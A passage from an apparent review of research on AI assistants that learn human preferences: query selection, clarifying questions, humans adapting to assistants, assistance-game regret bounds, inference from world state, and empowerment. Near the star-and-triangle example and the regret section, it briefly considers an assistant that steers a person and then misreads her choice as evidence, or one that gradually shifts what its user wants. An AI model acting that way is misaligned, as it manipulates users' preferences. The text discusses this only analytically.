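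Suppose half of the networks give a 99% probability that the person will prefer clip 1, and the other half give a 99% probability that she will prefer clip 2. Her answer will show which half is right, and the expected information gain is 0.92 bits. For another pair, half of the networks give clip 1 a probability of 51% and the other half give it 49%. Every prediction is close to 50%, so the expected gain is close to zero. Disagreement scores the two pairs equally because the networks' votes are evenly split on both.

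Information gain therefore looks like the better criterion, but the experiments don't clearly support it. The following scores are averages over three runs. A score of 100 matches training with the true reward, and 0 matches acting at random:

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| Running body | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
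| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Robot in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

Shin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is the best way to choose questions and beats random questions on all five tasks, but their figures show that random questions did better in the traffic task. The kitchen result also deserves caution, because even the true reward led to a raw score of only 0.3, which makes a small absolute difference look large.

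They chose these five tasks because asking questions could affect the results. With many other standard sets of recordings, a policy trained with a meaningless reward did about as well as one trained with the true reward. This happened especially when the recordings showed only experts, since copying the experts was enough to do well.

An agent can learn behaviour that no single recording shows in full. In one test, the recordings contained only trips between random points in an open area. One of the researchers compared short clips from these trips, and the agent learned to keep circling the area counter-clockwise. It could do this because the trips together covered every part of the circle. But if no recording shows the assistant handing the person a tool, asking her to compare recorded clips can't reveal how she feels about it, whichever clips are chosen.

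In a pilot study, six people taught the same circling behaviour. Each had answered 100 randomly chosen questions before the method selected from their answers. The study shows that people's answers were good enough to learn from, but not that the selection saved them effort.

### Dividing a budget between answers and comparisons

An assistant may also have to divide one budget between different kinds of question. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, study a version of this problem in which two AI models have each guessed a score for every item in a large collection. For a price of 1, a person will say which guess is closer to the truth. For a higher price, ρ, she will give the true score, which also shows which guess was closer. With a budget of B, the purchases have to satisfy

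ρ × number of true scores + number of comparisons ≤ B

The aim is to estimate a statistic of the whole collection as precisely as possible.

Dong and colleagues prove that comparisons can't replace true scores entirely. As the share of true scores approaches zero, the variance of the estimate grows without limit if a true score contains relevant information that the comparison lacks. Suppose the two guesses are 20 and 22. The person will say that 20 is closer whether the true score is 5 or 15, so the comparison can't reveal that both guesses are far too high.

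They also show when comparisons are worth buying. If the choice of what to buy doesn't depend on the individual item, the best plan includes some comparisons whenever

ρ > information gained from a true score / information gained from a comparison

Both gains are relative to what is already known from the free guesses. If a true score is four times as informative as a comparison but costs ten times as much, some of the budget should go to comparisons.

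The researchers tested their method with guesses from two language models on 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. For the same budget, it gave more precise estimates of how hedging words such as "maybe" relate to politeness than spending everything on true scores. But the researchers computed the answers to the comparison questions from the human ratings instead of asking people, so every comparison was correct. Real answers would contain mistakes, which would make comparisons less valuable.

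The study estimates a statistic rather than training an assistant, but the same difficulty can arise when an assistant builds a model of a person. Suppose the assistant uses the model to guess two actions and asks the person which is closer to what she would do. If she would do neither, her answer doesn't reveal her real action, and the assistant has to ask for it directly. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' finding that noisy comparisons can reveal almost everything about a reward, because that finding assumes comparisons between any two clips, whereas here the person can only choose between two guesses.

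### Clarifying questions in conversation

A language-model assistant can ask what the user means, and the user can answer in her own words. The hard part is recognising when a request is unclear. In the earlier customer-service example, acting at once earned 10 if the user's message was complete and −10 if it was not, while checking first always earned 6. Asking an unnecessary question therefore lowers the reward by 4, and failing to ask a necessary one lowers it by 16.

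Suppose half of all messages are incomplete. How often an assistant asks says little about how well it does:

| Assistant | Messages it asks about | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 0 |
| Asks at random | 50% | 3 |
| Always asks | 100% | 6 |
| Asks about 80% of incomplete and 10% of complete messages | 45% | 6.2 |
| Asks about exactly the incomplete messages | 50% | 8 |

The assistant that asks at random and the one that asks about exactly the incomplete messages ask equally often, but their rewards differ by 5. Experimenters therefore need to report separately how often an assistant asks about unclear requests and how often it asks about clear ones. An assistant that catches 80% of the incomplete messages barely does better than one that always asks, because it loses so much reward when it fails to ask a necessary question.

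Asking at the right time doesn't help if the question is bad. To measure how much the questions help, an experimenter can give an assistant the same tasks in three forms: with all the details, with some details missing and no chance to ask, and with the same details missing but questions allowed. If the assistant completes 80%, 40% and 60% of the tasks respectively, asking questions makes up for half of the 40-point drop caused by the missing details.

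The result also depends on who answers the questions. The simulated users on τ-bench gave more information at the start than real people did, so a test with such users may have too few incomplete messages to show when an assistant asks too rarely. The test may also exaggerate how much asking helps, since real users might ignore a question, misunderstand it or give up. Real users may also adapt to the assistant, for example by leaving out details once they have learned that it will ask for them.

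## Humans who change their policy in response to the assistant

A person's past behaviour is partly a reaction to the assistant she had at the time. For example, when users leave out details because they know an assistant will ask for them, records of how they used to write go out of date.

A cook may teach the assistant by choosing an action that shows which dish she wants. She may adapt to the assistant by no longer fetching plates once she notices that it always does. She may still be learning to cook, so that her actions improve regardless of what the assistant does. Or she may act on a belief about what the assistant will do next, and change her actions when that belief changes.

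Collecting more data doesn't always solve this. In the customer-service example, acting at once earns 10 if the message is complete and −10 if it isn't, while checking first earns 6. Suppose users write complete messages 90% of the time to an assistant that never checks, but only 60% of the time to one that always does. The assistant that never checks earns 8 on average. The one that always checks earns 6, and its records imply that acting at once would earn only 2, so it keeps checking. Those records are accurate, but they can't show that the same users would write more carefully if it stopped. To find out, it would have to stop checking long enough for users to change their habits.

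### How many policies the person accepts

Bhambri and colleagues define human flexibility as the number of different policies a person is willing to follow in the shared task. They write it as ε, but use the symbol inconsistently. Their formula sets the number of policies equal to ε − 1, so a person with a single policy would have ε = 2. Their explanation of the formula gives such a person ε = 0. Their definition of Specified Orchestration, the reference case with one fully accessible human policy, gives ε = 1, which is the only one of the three values that equals the number of policies.

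A human's willingness to follow any of several policies can help or hurt the team, depending on who chooses the policy. Suppose a person is willing to carry a table out through the front door, the back door or the garage, and the team earns a reward of 10 if the assistant goes the same way and 0 otherwise. If the assistant can choose the route, the team earns 10 every time. If the person chooses at random and the assistant has to commit before she moves, the team earns 3.3 on average. If the assistant can watch her first step before choosing, the team recovers most of the lost reward.

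Bhambri and colleagues simulated a human who chooses among three policies by drawing one at random at the start of each episode. The assistant could obtain the human's actions throughout training. In both the highway and Cheetah tasks, its returns were lower than with a human who followed one fixed policy. The drop was larger in Cheetah, where the human and the assistant share a body.

The assistant in this experiment chose its actions from the current state alone, so it could identify which of the three policies it was facing only when the current positions and speeds revealed it. Assistants trained with partner populations usually have a memory for identifying the partner's policy, and a memory might have reduced the loss here. The average reward would also fall if one of the three policies allowed less reward than the fixed one, even with an ideal assistant. The simulated human switched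 policies at random, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a person changes policy in response to the assistant.

### Twenty cooks and a helper

Bhambri and colleagues also ran a study with 20 people, who cooked and delivered onion soup with a helper agent in a modified version of Overcooked. In the adaptive condition, participants chose their own actions and the instructions asked them to adapt to the helper. In the other condition, they received a fixed plan, and the screen highlighted the next action in red.

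In the adaptive condition, six participants adapted by taking a bowl from the station where the helper passes things across, and two of them finished the task. Ten others kept to their own strategy, taking a bowl from their own dispenser, and all ten finished. Everyone finished with the fixed plan. Participants were active for an average of 82 seconds when adapting and 52 seconds with the fixed plan, a statistically significant difference (p ≈ 0.03).

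The paper doesn't explain what the remaining four participants did, and the comparison depends on them. Among the 16 it describes, all four who failed had adapted. If adapting made no difference, this would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But if the other four failed without adapting, then 10 of 14 people succeeded without adapting and 2 of 6 succeeded after adapting. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Participants also chose whether to adapt, so those who did may already have been unsure what to do.

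The time difference is also hard to interpret because following a highlighted instruction is faster than making a decision, whether or not a partner is involved. A fairer test would let people pick a strategy and keep to it without prompts. The paper calls the adaptive condition the first treatment, and if everyone played it first, practice would have made them faster in the second treatment too.

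The ratings point in the same direction as the times, but weakly. On a five-point scale, average frustration with deciding the next action was 2.75 when adapting and 2.2 with the plan, with standard deviations of about 1.5. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant the two conditions were equal, participants rated their efficiency in completing the task at 3.95.

Bhambri and colleagues argue that training an assistant to respond well to everyone often leaves the person to adapt to the assistant. Their study suggests that adapting can take time and effort, though it can't show how much.

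### Actions chosen to be informative

People also change their behaviour to help the assistant understand them. In the kitchen task of Malik and colleagues, the person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). The robot begins by preparing meat. A person who ignores that the robot is learning is equally likely to start with meat, bread or tomatoes if she wants soup, and with meat or bread if she wants a sandwich.

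Only tomatoes settle the question. If the two dishes are equally likely and she starts with bread, the assistant's belief in the sandwich rises from 0.5 to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6

Meat gives the same result, so the assistant is still unsure five times out of six.

A human who expects the assistant to interpret her actions acts differently: she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Two players can prepare four units in two steps and a sandwich needs only three, so she can wait for one step before they both prepare bread. Waiting would waste time if she were working alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that she doesn't want soup, because she would have prepared tomatoes if she did. With these policies, the team always prepared the right dish, whereas a human who ignored the assistant's need to learn got the wrong result up to half the time.

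To find such solutions, a planning program has to let the human's policy depend on the assistant's plan. In the Boltzmann formula, the value Q of each of her actions then includes how the assistant will respond to it. The assistant's best plan also depends on her policy, and Malik and colleagues avoid this circularity by planning backwards from the last step. When the program plans her action at any step, it has already calculated how the assistant would respond to each option, so it can find her best action for every possible dish without searching through every rule that assigns her actions to dishes. With three dishes and two ingredients, this reduced the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four dishes, the older method ran out of memory.

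Teaching also made the team less sensitive to mistakes. The following success rates come from simulations with four recipes. Each one averages the results of two assistants, one of which expected the human to act perfectly and one of which expected some errors:

| Simulated human | Assistant expects teaching | Assistant doesn't expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches, no errors | 100% | 88% |
| Teaches, some errors | 97% | 86% |
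| Doesn't teach, no errors | 71% | 68% |
| Doesn't teach, some errors | 38% | 43% |

Whether the human taught mattered much more than whether the assistant expected her to. Preparing tomatoes is strong evidence that she wants soup, whether or not the assistant expects teaching. An assistant that does expect it can also learn from actions such as waiting, which are informative only if she chose them in order to teach.

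In a pilot study by the same team, 12 people each worked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and one not. The first robot did better on average across all tasks, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). It did clearly better only on the hardest task, which had five recipes and which each person attempted once with each robot. Ten of the 12 people preferred the first robot.

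The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", so the study doesn't show whether people teach without being told to. However, many participants said they behaved similarly with both robots, and one described picking ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible. Most participants had a technical background, and the task had only two steps, which is short enough to plan in one's head, whereas choosing an informative action is harder in a task that takes an hour.

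### What the person believes about the assistant

A person may also watch the assistant to work out what it is about to do. Suppose she and the assistant have to fetch a fire extinguisher and connect a hydrant, and she is standing closer to the hydrant. An assistant that expects her to take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. But if she reacts to the assistant's movements, it can set off towards the hydrant, and she will fetch the extinguisher.

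Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built an assistant that plans for such reactions. They used a framework from economics called level-k reasoning. A level-0 player ignores the other players. A level-1 player assumes that the others are at level 0 and responds to what she expects them to do. In their model, the human is at level 1 and applies Bayes' rule to the assistant's moves:

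belief(assistant's goal | moves so far) ∝ prior(goal) × the product of π(move | state, goal) over all moves

This is the same rule an assistant uses to infer a person's goal, with the roles reversed. For π, the model uses a policy cloned from human movement rather than the shortest path, on the assumption that people expect an assistant to move roughly as they do.

The experiments used an 8 by 8 grid. Each player could reach a star and a triangle of their own, and the team scored if both ended on the same shape without colliding. The players couldn't communicate, but they saw each other's moves.

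First, 190 people played 30 games each while the researchers told them which shape to aim for. A clone trained on these games predicted 79% of moves in new data. Predicting that people would take the shortest path was correct for only 45%.

Next, 300 people watched short sequences of moves and guessed which goal a player was heading for. When the AI was only trying to reach its goal, they guessed correctly only about 55% to 60% of the time. They did better when the AI's training also rewarded moves that let the belief model infer the goal, and best when that model used the clone.

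Finally, 400 people played 30 games each with one of five assistants. The one trained with the belief model did best, significantly better than an assistant trained with the clone alone (p < 0.0001). The paper shows these scores only in a chart, but it gives figures for simulated humans:

| Simulated human | Fictitious Co-Play | Trained with the clone | Trained with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
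| Ignores the assistant's moves | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the assistant's goal | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Planning for a person who reacts to the assistant does about 0.05 worse if she doesn't react and about 0.11 better if she does. The belief-based assistant did best with real people, so enough of them seem to have reacted for this planning to help.

In one layout, the belief-based assistant helped by moving upwards at the start, which showed clearly that it was heading for the star, and 10 of 12 people went to the star too. An assistant trained in self-play moved downwards, which could have meant either goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up on the same shape as the assistant. In another layout, both assistants waited until the person had shown a clear preference, and did about equally well.

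The belief model is not very accurate. In a related experiment on a smaller grid with two possible goals, it agreed with people's guesses about an agent's goal only 58% of the time. An assistant can probably still benefit from it, because practising with a partner who follows signals rewards the assistant for signalling clearly, and clear signals also help people who reason differently from the model. Yu and colleagues note that they assume stable beliefs, whereas people may get better at predicting an AI the longer they work with it.

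In these games, both shapes were worth the same, so it didn't matter who led. An assistant that still has to learn what the person wants can be misled by its own influence. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer the star or the triangle, and left to herself she goes to her favourite 90% of the time. If she goes to the star, the assistant can be 90% sure that she prefers it. Now suppose the assistant heads for the star first. She follows with probability 0.95 if she prefers the star, and with probability 0.7 if she prefers the triangle, because arriving at different shapes earns nothing. Her choice of the star now supports a belief of only

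0.95 / (0.95 + 0.7) ≈ 0.58

If the assistant forgets that it led her, it will still be 90% sure. It might then lead her to the star every time and treat each visit as further evidence that she likes it.

### A game that repeats with changing preferences

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that a human and an assistant who keep adjusting to each other can settle on a good way of working together, if both follow suitable learning algorithms. Neither player in their setting knows what the other will do, whereas the human in the work of Kleine Büning and colleagues sees the assistant's policy before she responds.

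The game has T rounds, and each one goes as follows:

1. The human sees her current preference θ, which may differ from the one in the last round, and chooses an action.
2. The assistant sees her action but not θ, and responds with an action of its own.
3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1, and both see it.

Unlike in the original assistance game, the assistant may learn from the rewards, but each reward measures only how well one response suited one preference that the assistant never saw.

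Suppose a person presses one of two buttons each morning, and the assistant then brings tea, coffee or cocoa. The reward is 1 if it brings the drink she wants. Over 1,000 mornings, she wants tea 500 times, coffee 300 times and cocoa 200 times. She can't signal three different drinks with two buttons. The pair does best by using one button for tea and the other for coffee, which earns 800, but nobody has told the assistant what the buttons mean.

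Assistance regret compares what the pair earned with the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

regret = α × (reward of the best fixed pair) − (reward earned)

With α = 1, a pair that earned 600 has a regret of 200. The paper's guarantees use α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which lowers the target to about 506 and the same pair's regret to −94. If the average regret per round goes to zero, the pair will in the long run earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. This guarantee can be weak. In this example, an assistant that ignores the buttons and always brings tea earns 500, which is almost the target.

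### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

The limit arises because a good joint plan is hard to compute. Suppose the assistant brings a tray instead of a single drink, and each possible tray holds a different selection. With k buttons, the pair can use only k trays, so they need to find the k trays that together satisfy her on the most mornings, which is known as the maximum coverage problem.

A simple approach is to pick the most useful tray first, then the one that satisfies her on the most of the remaining mornings, and so on. Each pick closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current total and the best possible one. After k picks, the remaining gap is therefore at most

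(1 − 1/k)^k

of the best total. That is 25% for two trays and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows. The approach works because each additional tray adds less than it would have added earlier, a property called submodularity. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that planning in an assistance game has the same property, even when the human's actions affect the reward directly. Their own algorithm solves a smoothed version of the problem and then rounds the solution, which also guarantees 63%.

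Feige showed in 1998 that doing better than this on maximum coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use that result to prove that, for any α above 1 − 1/e, no pair of algorithms with a practical running time per round can keep regret low in every game. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP (RP ≠ NP).

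Finding the best pair of human and assistant policies is hardest in large games. With two buttons and three drinks, there are only 2³ × 3² = 72 pairs, so a computer can try them all. With 20 preferences, 10 human actions and 20 assistant responses, there are about 10³³ pairs, which is too many to try.

### A steady human and a quick assistant

The human's algorithm uses an imaginary planner that chooses policies for both players, based on the preferences she has had so far. She follows her half of the plan, but the assistant never sees its own half and has to discover it by trial and error. For each button, it keeps a separate record of which responses have earned the most lately.

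If the planner changes the meaning of the buttons, part of what the assistant has learned becomes wrong. Suppose it needs 20 mornings to relearn them. If the meanings change every 25 mornings, it spends 80% of its time relearning. If they change every 500, it spends 4%. The human should therefore change her policy rarely, and the assistant should give recent experience more weight so that it notices changes quickly. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues express this as a bound:

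regret of the pair ≤ regret of the planner + cost of the assistant's relearning + a small term for unusually frequent changes

The rate at which the total regret grows follows from the second term. If the human's policy stays the same within each of p periods, a good tracking algorithm loses at most on the order of √(T × p). The planner can keep its own regret to about √T while changing its mind only about √T times. Leaving out logarithms and the size of the game, relearning therefore costs about

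√(T × √T) = T^(3/4)

If the players agree on a code in advance, the assistant doesn't have to relearn by trial and error, and the total falls to about T^(1/2). When the planner chooses a new policy for the assistant, the human first plays a random sequence of actions that both players agreed on at the start, then spells out the new policy with further actions. With 10 actions for each player and 10,000 rounds, the opening sequence takes 8 rounds and the policy another 10. The chance that the opening sequence ever appears by accident is at most 1 in 10,000. No algorithm can do better than T^(1/2) in every game.

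Halving the average regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds when total regret grows as T^(3/4), compared with 4 times as many at T^(1/2). The number of rounds needed also depends on the size of the game. With 10 actions each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the T^(3/4) bound rules out a total loss only after about 100 million rounds, and the T^(1/2) bound after about 40,000. Real pairs may learn much faster than these worst-case bounds, but the paper contains no experiments.

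The guarantees also require that her preferences don't change in response to what the assistant did earlier, though they may change every morning for other reasons. If an opponent could choose each new preference after seeing the past rounds, then with three preferences and two buttons the pair would lose at least a sixth of a point per round compared with the full reward of the best pair, however long it played. Real preferences aren't chosen by an opponent, but people do come to like what they are used to, and the theorems don't cover an assistant that gradually changes what its user wants.

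### Whether people would follow the human algorithm

The method demands much more of the human than of the assistant. The assistant needs only a list of its own actions and the rewards it receives. The human has to know how much every combination of actions would be worth under every preference she might have, remember all her past preferences, and run an optimisation procedure with random sampling in every round, which nobody does in everyday tasks.

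Her phone could do the calculations and show her which button to press. That would resemble the fixed plan in the Overcooked study, where people followed highlighted instructions quickly and all finished. But she would have to tell the phone which drink she wants, and the phone could then send that to the assistant directly.

The algorithm also requires the human to stick to her plan while the assistant learns, because the planner takes into account only her preferences and not the assistant's behaviour. If the plan uses the left button for tea and the assistant keeps bringing coffee, she has to keep pressing the left button until it learns. Many people would try the other button instead. In the last experiment of Yu and colleagues, a model of people's moves was right 61% of the time when it used randomly guessed goals, and 73% when it treated people as inferring the assistant's goal and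 reacting to it. Such reactions make people's policies less stable, and the assistant needs a stable policy to learn from.

Other evidence suggests that people meet some of the requirements without any algorithm. Half of the participants in the Overcooked study kept to their own strategy despite instructions to adapt. Many participants in the pilot study by Malik and colleagues said they chose similar actions whichever robot they worked with. Such habits are stable and may also be informative.

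Part of the guarantee still holds if a person's habits change rarely and don't depend on what the assistant does. The assistant's algorithm will then earn almost as much as the best response to those habits. How much that response earns depends on the habits. If she uses one button for tea and the other for everything else, the assistant can learn to bring tea and coffee, and the pair earns 800 over the 1,000 mornings. If she presses the same button whatever she wants, the best response is to bring tea every time, which earns 500.

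## Helping without observed actions or without an inferred goal

An assistant that starts work in someone's home has not seen what she did there before it arrived. But it can see the result, such as an intact vase in a busy room, and may be able to infer from it what she wants. Another kind of assistant tries to increase her influence over what happens next without trying to infer her goal, though this usually requires observing her actions.

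### What an intact vase reveals

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it by now. Since the vase is still intact, the robot can infer that it should avoid it too.

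Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase knocks it over on half of her walks across the room, and a person who cares knocks it over on 1% of hers. The probability that the vase is still intact after five walks is 0.03 if she doesn't care and 0.95 if she does. If caring and not caring were equally likely at first, then by Bayes' rule, seeing the vase intact after five walks raises the probability that she cares to 0.97. Seeing it intact after one walk would raise that probability only to 0.66.

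This works only if her actions leave traces. The room also has carpets, but it looks the same whether or not she walked on them, so the robot learns little about how she feels about carpets. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet that does show footprints. If it is pristine, people must have avoided it, and the robot should probably do the same.

### Adding up the possible pasts

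The robot doesn't know which route Alice took, so the method considers every past that could have led to the present state:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ), over all pasts of h steps that end in s₀

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot starts, and θ describes what Alice wants. The probability of a past is the probability of its first state, multiplied at each step by the probability that Alice would choose the action she took and the probability that this action would lead to the next state.

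With five possible actions and ten steps, there are almost 10 million sequences of actions. The algorithm avoids listing them by moving forward one step at a time and keeping a running total for each state. It then looks for the θ that best explains the present state:

1. Guess how much Alice values each feature of the world, such as the number of broken vases.
2. Work out how a noisily rational person with these values would act.
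3. Weight every past that ends in the present state by its probability for such a person.
4. Adjust the values to make these pasts more probable, and repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

The inferred reward is usually highest in the present state, so a robot that followed only this reward would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add it to the reward for the task that Alice requested, with a weight that balances the two.

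### Early results in small gridworlds

They tested the idea in five simulated environments and compared it with three alternatives. One robot followed the instruction alone. Another also paid a penalty for any change to the features of the present state, and a third paid one for making other states harder to reach. The researchers tuned the balance between the instruction and the added term for every method. The table shows which robots behaved as intended:

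| Environment | Instruction alone | Penalty for change | Penalty for lost states | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, with no instruction | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train that needs a battery, mentioned in the instruction | Yes | With a small penalty | With a small penalty | Yes |
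| Train that needs a battery, not mentioned | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot that avoided change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays in the same place. In the apple environment, the robot saw two apples in a basket that had been empty, inferred that Alice wanted apples there, and harvested more. Neither penalty could lead a robot to harvest apples for Alice, since both only discourage it from changing things.

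In the battery environment, the robot also inferred that Alice disliked spare batteries. She had used one to keep the train running, and wanting a running train looks almost the same as wanting fewer batteries. The robot still did the right thing, but the wrong inference could lead it to act wrongly in a house without a train.

The method failed with the distant vase because Alice would not have walked near it anyway. The robot did avoid the vase when the researchers no longer told it where she had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid it.

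The assumed length of that past matters too. If the robot assumes that Alice has taken only one or two actions, it learns little, because those actions could have served many goals. If it assumes too long a past, it still learns what to avoid, since a vase that stays intact for longer is stronger evidence that she took care not to break it. But it underestimates how much she wants apples, because collecting only two in 100 steps suggests little interest in them.

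These were small proof-of-concept tests with simulated histories. The robot knew exactly how each environment worked. It needed this knowledge to distinguish what Alice had caused from what would have happened anyway. The researchers also chose the relevant features by hand and assumed that Alice was noisily rational. Without some assumption about how people plan, an intact vase would be consistent with any goal.

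Some preferences leave no such evidence because nobody had to act on them. People want the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but they didn't put it there, so the method would not infer that they want to keep it.

### Simulating the past with learned models

An algorithm cannot keep a total for every state when a state consists of many continuous quantities, such as the angles and speeds of a body's joints. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) samples possible pasts instead. The algorithm trains one model to predict which action led to a given state and another to predict the state before that action. It then applies the two in turn to simulate backwards from the present.

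The algorithm then compares two simulations. The first runs backwards from the present state. The second starts where the first ended and runs forwards, with a simulated person who acts as if the current guess about her reward were correct. Suppose the current guess is that she wants to break the vase. The backward simulation contains an intact vase because it starts from the present state, whereas the forward simulation ends with a broken one. The algorithm therefore lowers its estimate of the reward for broken vases. It stops changing the estimate when the two simulations contain the same features.

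The algorithm starts by simulating one step into the past and goes further back as its estimate of the reward stabilises. Lindner and colleagues found this gradual increase crucial, because errors in the learned models add up over long simulations. A variational autoencoder learns the features, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The method still needs a simulator of the environment and assumes that the human is noisily rational.

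The tests used simulated bodies and a balancing pole, and the observed states came from trained policies instead of people. From a few states, the algorithm learned to perform the original task fairly well. In some cases, it could imitate a skill, such as balancing on one front leg, from a single state. That state included the speed and position of every joint, which is much more information than a photograph would contain.

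A state can also mislead the assistant if the person had no time to arrange it. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess doesn't show how clean he would like the room to be.

### Empowerment

Both of these methods still infer a goal. Empowerment is an alternative that doesn't require one. It measures how much a person's actions can affect the states that follow. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition that Klyubin and others published in 2005:

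empowerment = max I(A; S′ | s), over all ways of choosing A

A is the person's next action or sequence of actions, s is the current state, and S′ is the state that results. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing her actions reduces uncertainty about S′. The maximum is over all the ways she could act, including ways she never does.

Suppose a person is about to leave a room with two usable exits that lead to different places. She can choose between two outcomes, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If an assistant unlocks two more exits that lead to two other places, her empowerment doubles to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, even if she only wanted help with a heavy box.

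Moving the box would increase her empowerment only if it changed where she could go. If the box blocked a third exit, moving it would increase her empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. If every exit led to the same corridor, her empowerment would be zero, however many exits there were.

### Rewarding the assistant for the person's influence

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment, which drops the maximum and considers how the person really acts:

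effective empowerment = average of Σ γᵗ × I(her action at step t; a later state | the state at step t)

If she takes the left exit 90% of the time and the right one 10% of the time, her choice carries 0.47 bits of information. Unlocking two exits that she never uses doesn't change this figure. If she always takes the left exit, the figure is zero because her action is certain in advance. The measure therefore depends on her doing different things at different times.

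To estimate it, the researchers train networks to recognise which later states tend to follow a given situation. One estimate takes her action into account and the other doesn't. The difference between them becomes the assistant's reward:

reward = log [P(later state | her action) / P(later state)]

Both probabilities also depend on the current state and the assistant's own action. Suppose she reaches the kitchen with probability 0.8 after turning left and 0.4 on average over all her actions. If she turns left and reaches the kitchen, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.4) = 1 bit. If the assistant has blocked the corridor, so that the probability is 0.4 whichever way she turns, the reward is zero.

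The assistant repeatedly acts alongside the person, updates these estimates and improves its policy by reinforcement learning. It has to plan ahead, because clearing a path may increase her influence only several steps later. A version that maximised only the immediate reward did far worse.

The researchers also prove that high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward if the person is noisily rational, every state is reachable and the planning horizon is long enough. The average covers many possible goals, with none favoured in advance, so the result doesn't guarantee anything for a particular person, who may want one specific thing.

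### Tests with blocks and soup

In the first test, a simulated human had to reach a goal on a grid while the assistant moved blocks out of the way. The main comparison was with AvE, a 2020 method by Du and others that estimates empowerment from how much the final states of random simulations vary. With two blocks, both methods ended with similar results, but the new one learned more slowly. With five, seven or ten blocks, the new method earned much more reward than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

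The second test used Overcooked with a cloned human as the partner. These are the average scores:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment assistant did best in all three kitchens. But the method that inferred a reward was no better than a random assistant in one kitchen and much worse than one in another, so beating it doesn't show that inferring a goal is a bad idea in general. In the Coordination Ring, the gain was only 2.4 points, far less than the value of a single soup.

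In that kitchen, the assistant learned to wait for the human to put an onion in a pot before adding another to the same pot. It followed her choice even though a second pot was nearly full, and this made her action matter more.

The assistant in these tests needed no model of the human's goals, but it had to see each of her actions and what followed, and it learned by trial and error while she acted. It used her actions only to measure their effects, not as evidence of what she wanted. Myers and colleagues list the need to observe actions as one of the method's main limitations. They also did not test the method with real people, who would be less patient than a clone during training.

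### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Ellis and colleagues apply empowerment to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. If the next few lines are predictable, writing them gives the programmer little influence over how the program turns out, so the assistant should write those lines and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

Their method learns from existing programs, without ratings or live interaction. It cuts a program at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to produce the longest continuation that satisfies

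−log₂ P(continuation | text so far) < η

A higher threshold η allows longer suggestions. In the simulated tests, η was 0.32, so the probability of the whole suggestion had to stay above 0.8. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.4, the first three together have a probability of 0.90, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.36. The assistant therefore learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

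The connection between predictability and empowerment is approximate. Predictable text can't carry much information about the future, but text can be hard to predict and still carry none. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but have no effect on what the program does, and the assistant would still stop and leave the name to the programmer.

The researchers first tested the method with language models in the role of the programmer, who could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens of her own. A token is a short piece of text. The figures show the share of 554 programming problems solved, with the best of the other training methods or untrained assistants for comparison:

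| Assistant | Gemma as programmer: empowerment | Gemma: best alternative | Llama as programmer: empowerment | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method did best in every pairing, although the gap between 21.8% and 19.8% is about the size of the standard error. None of the comparisons included a programmer working alone, so they don't show how much the assistants helped, or whether a bad one made the programmer do worse.

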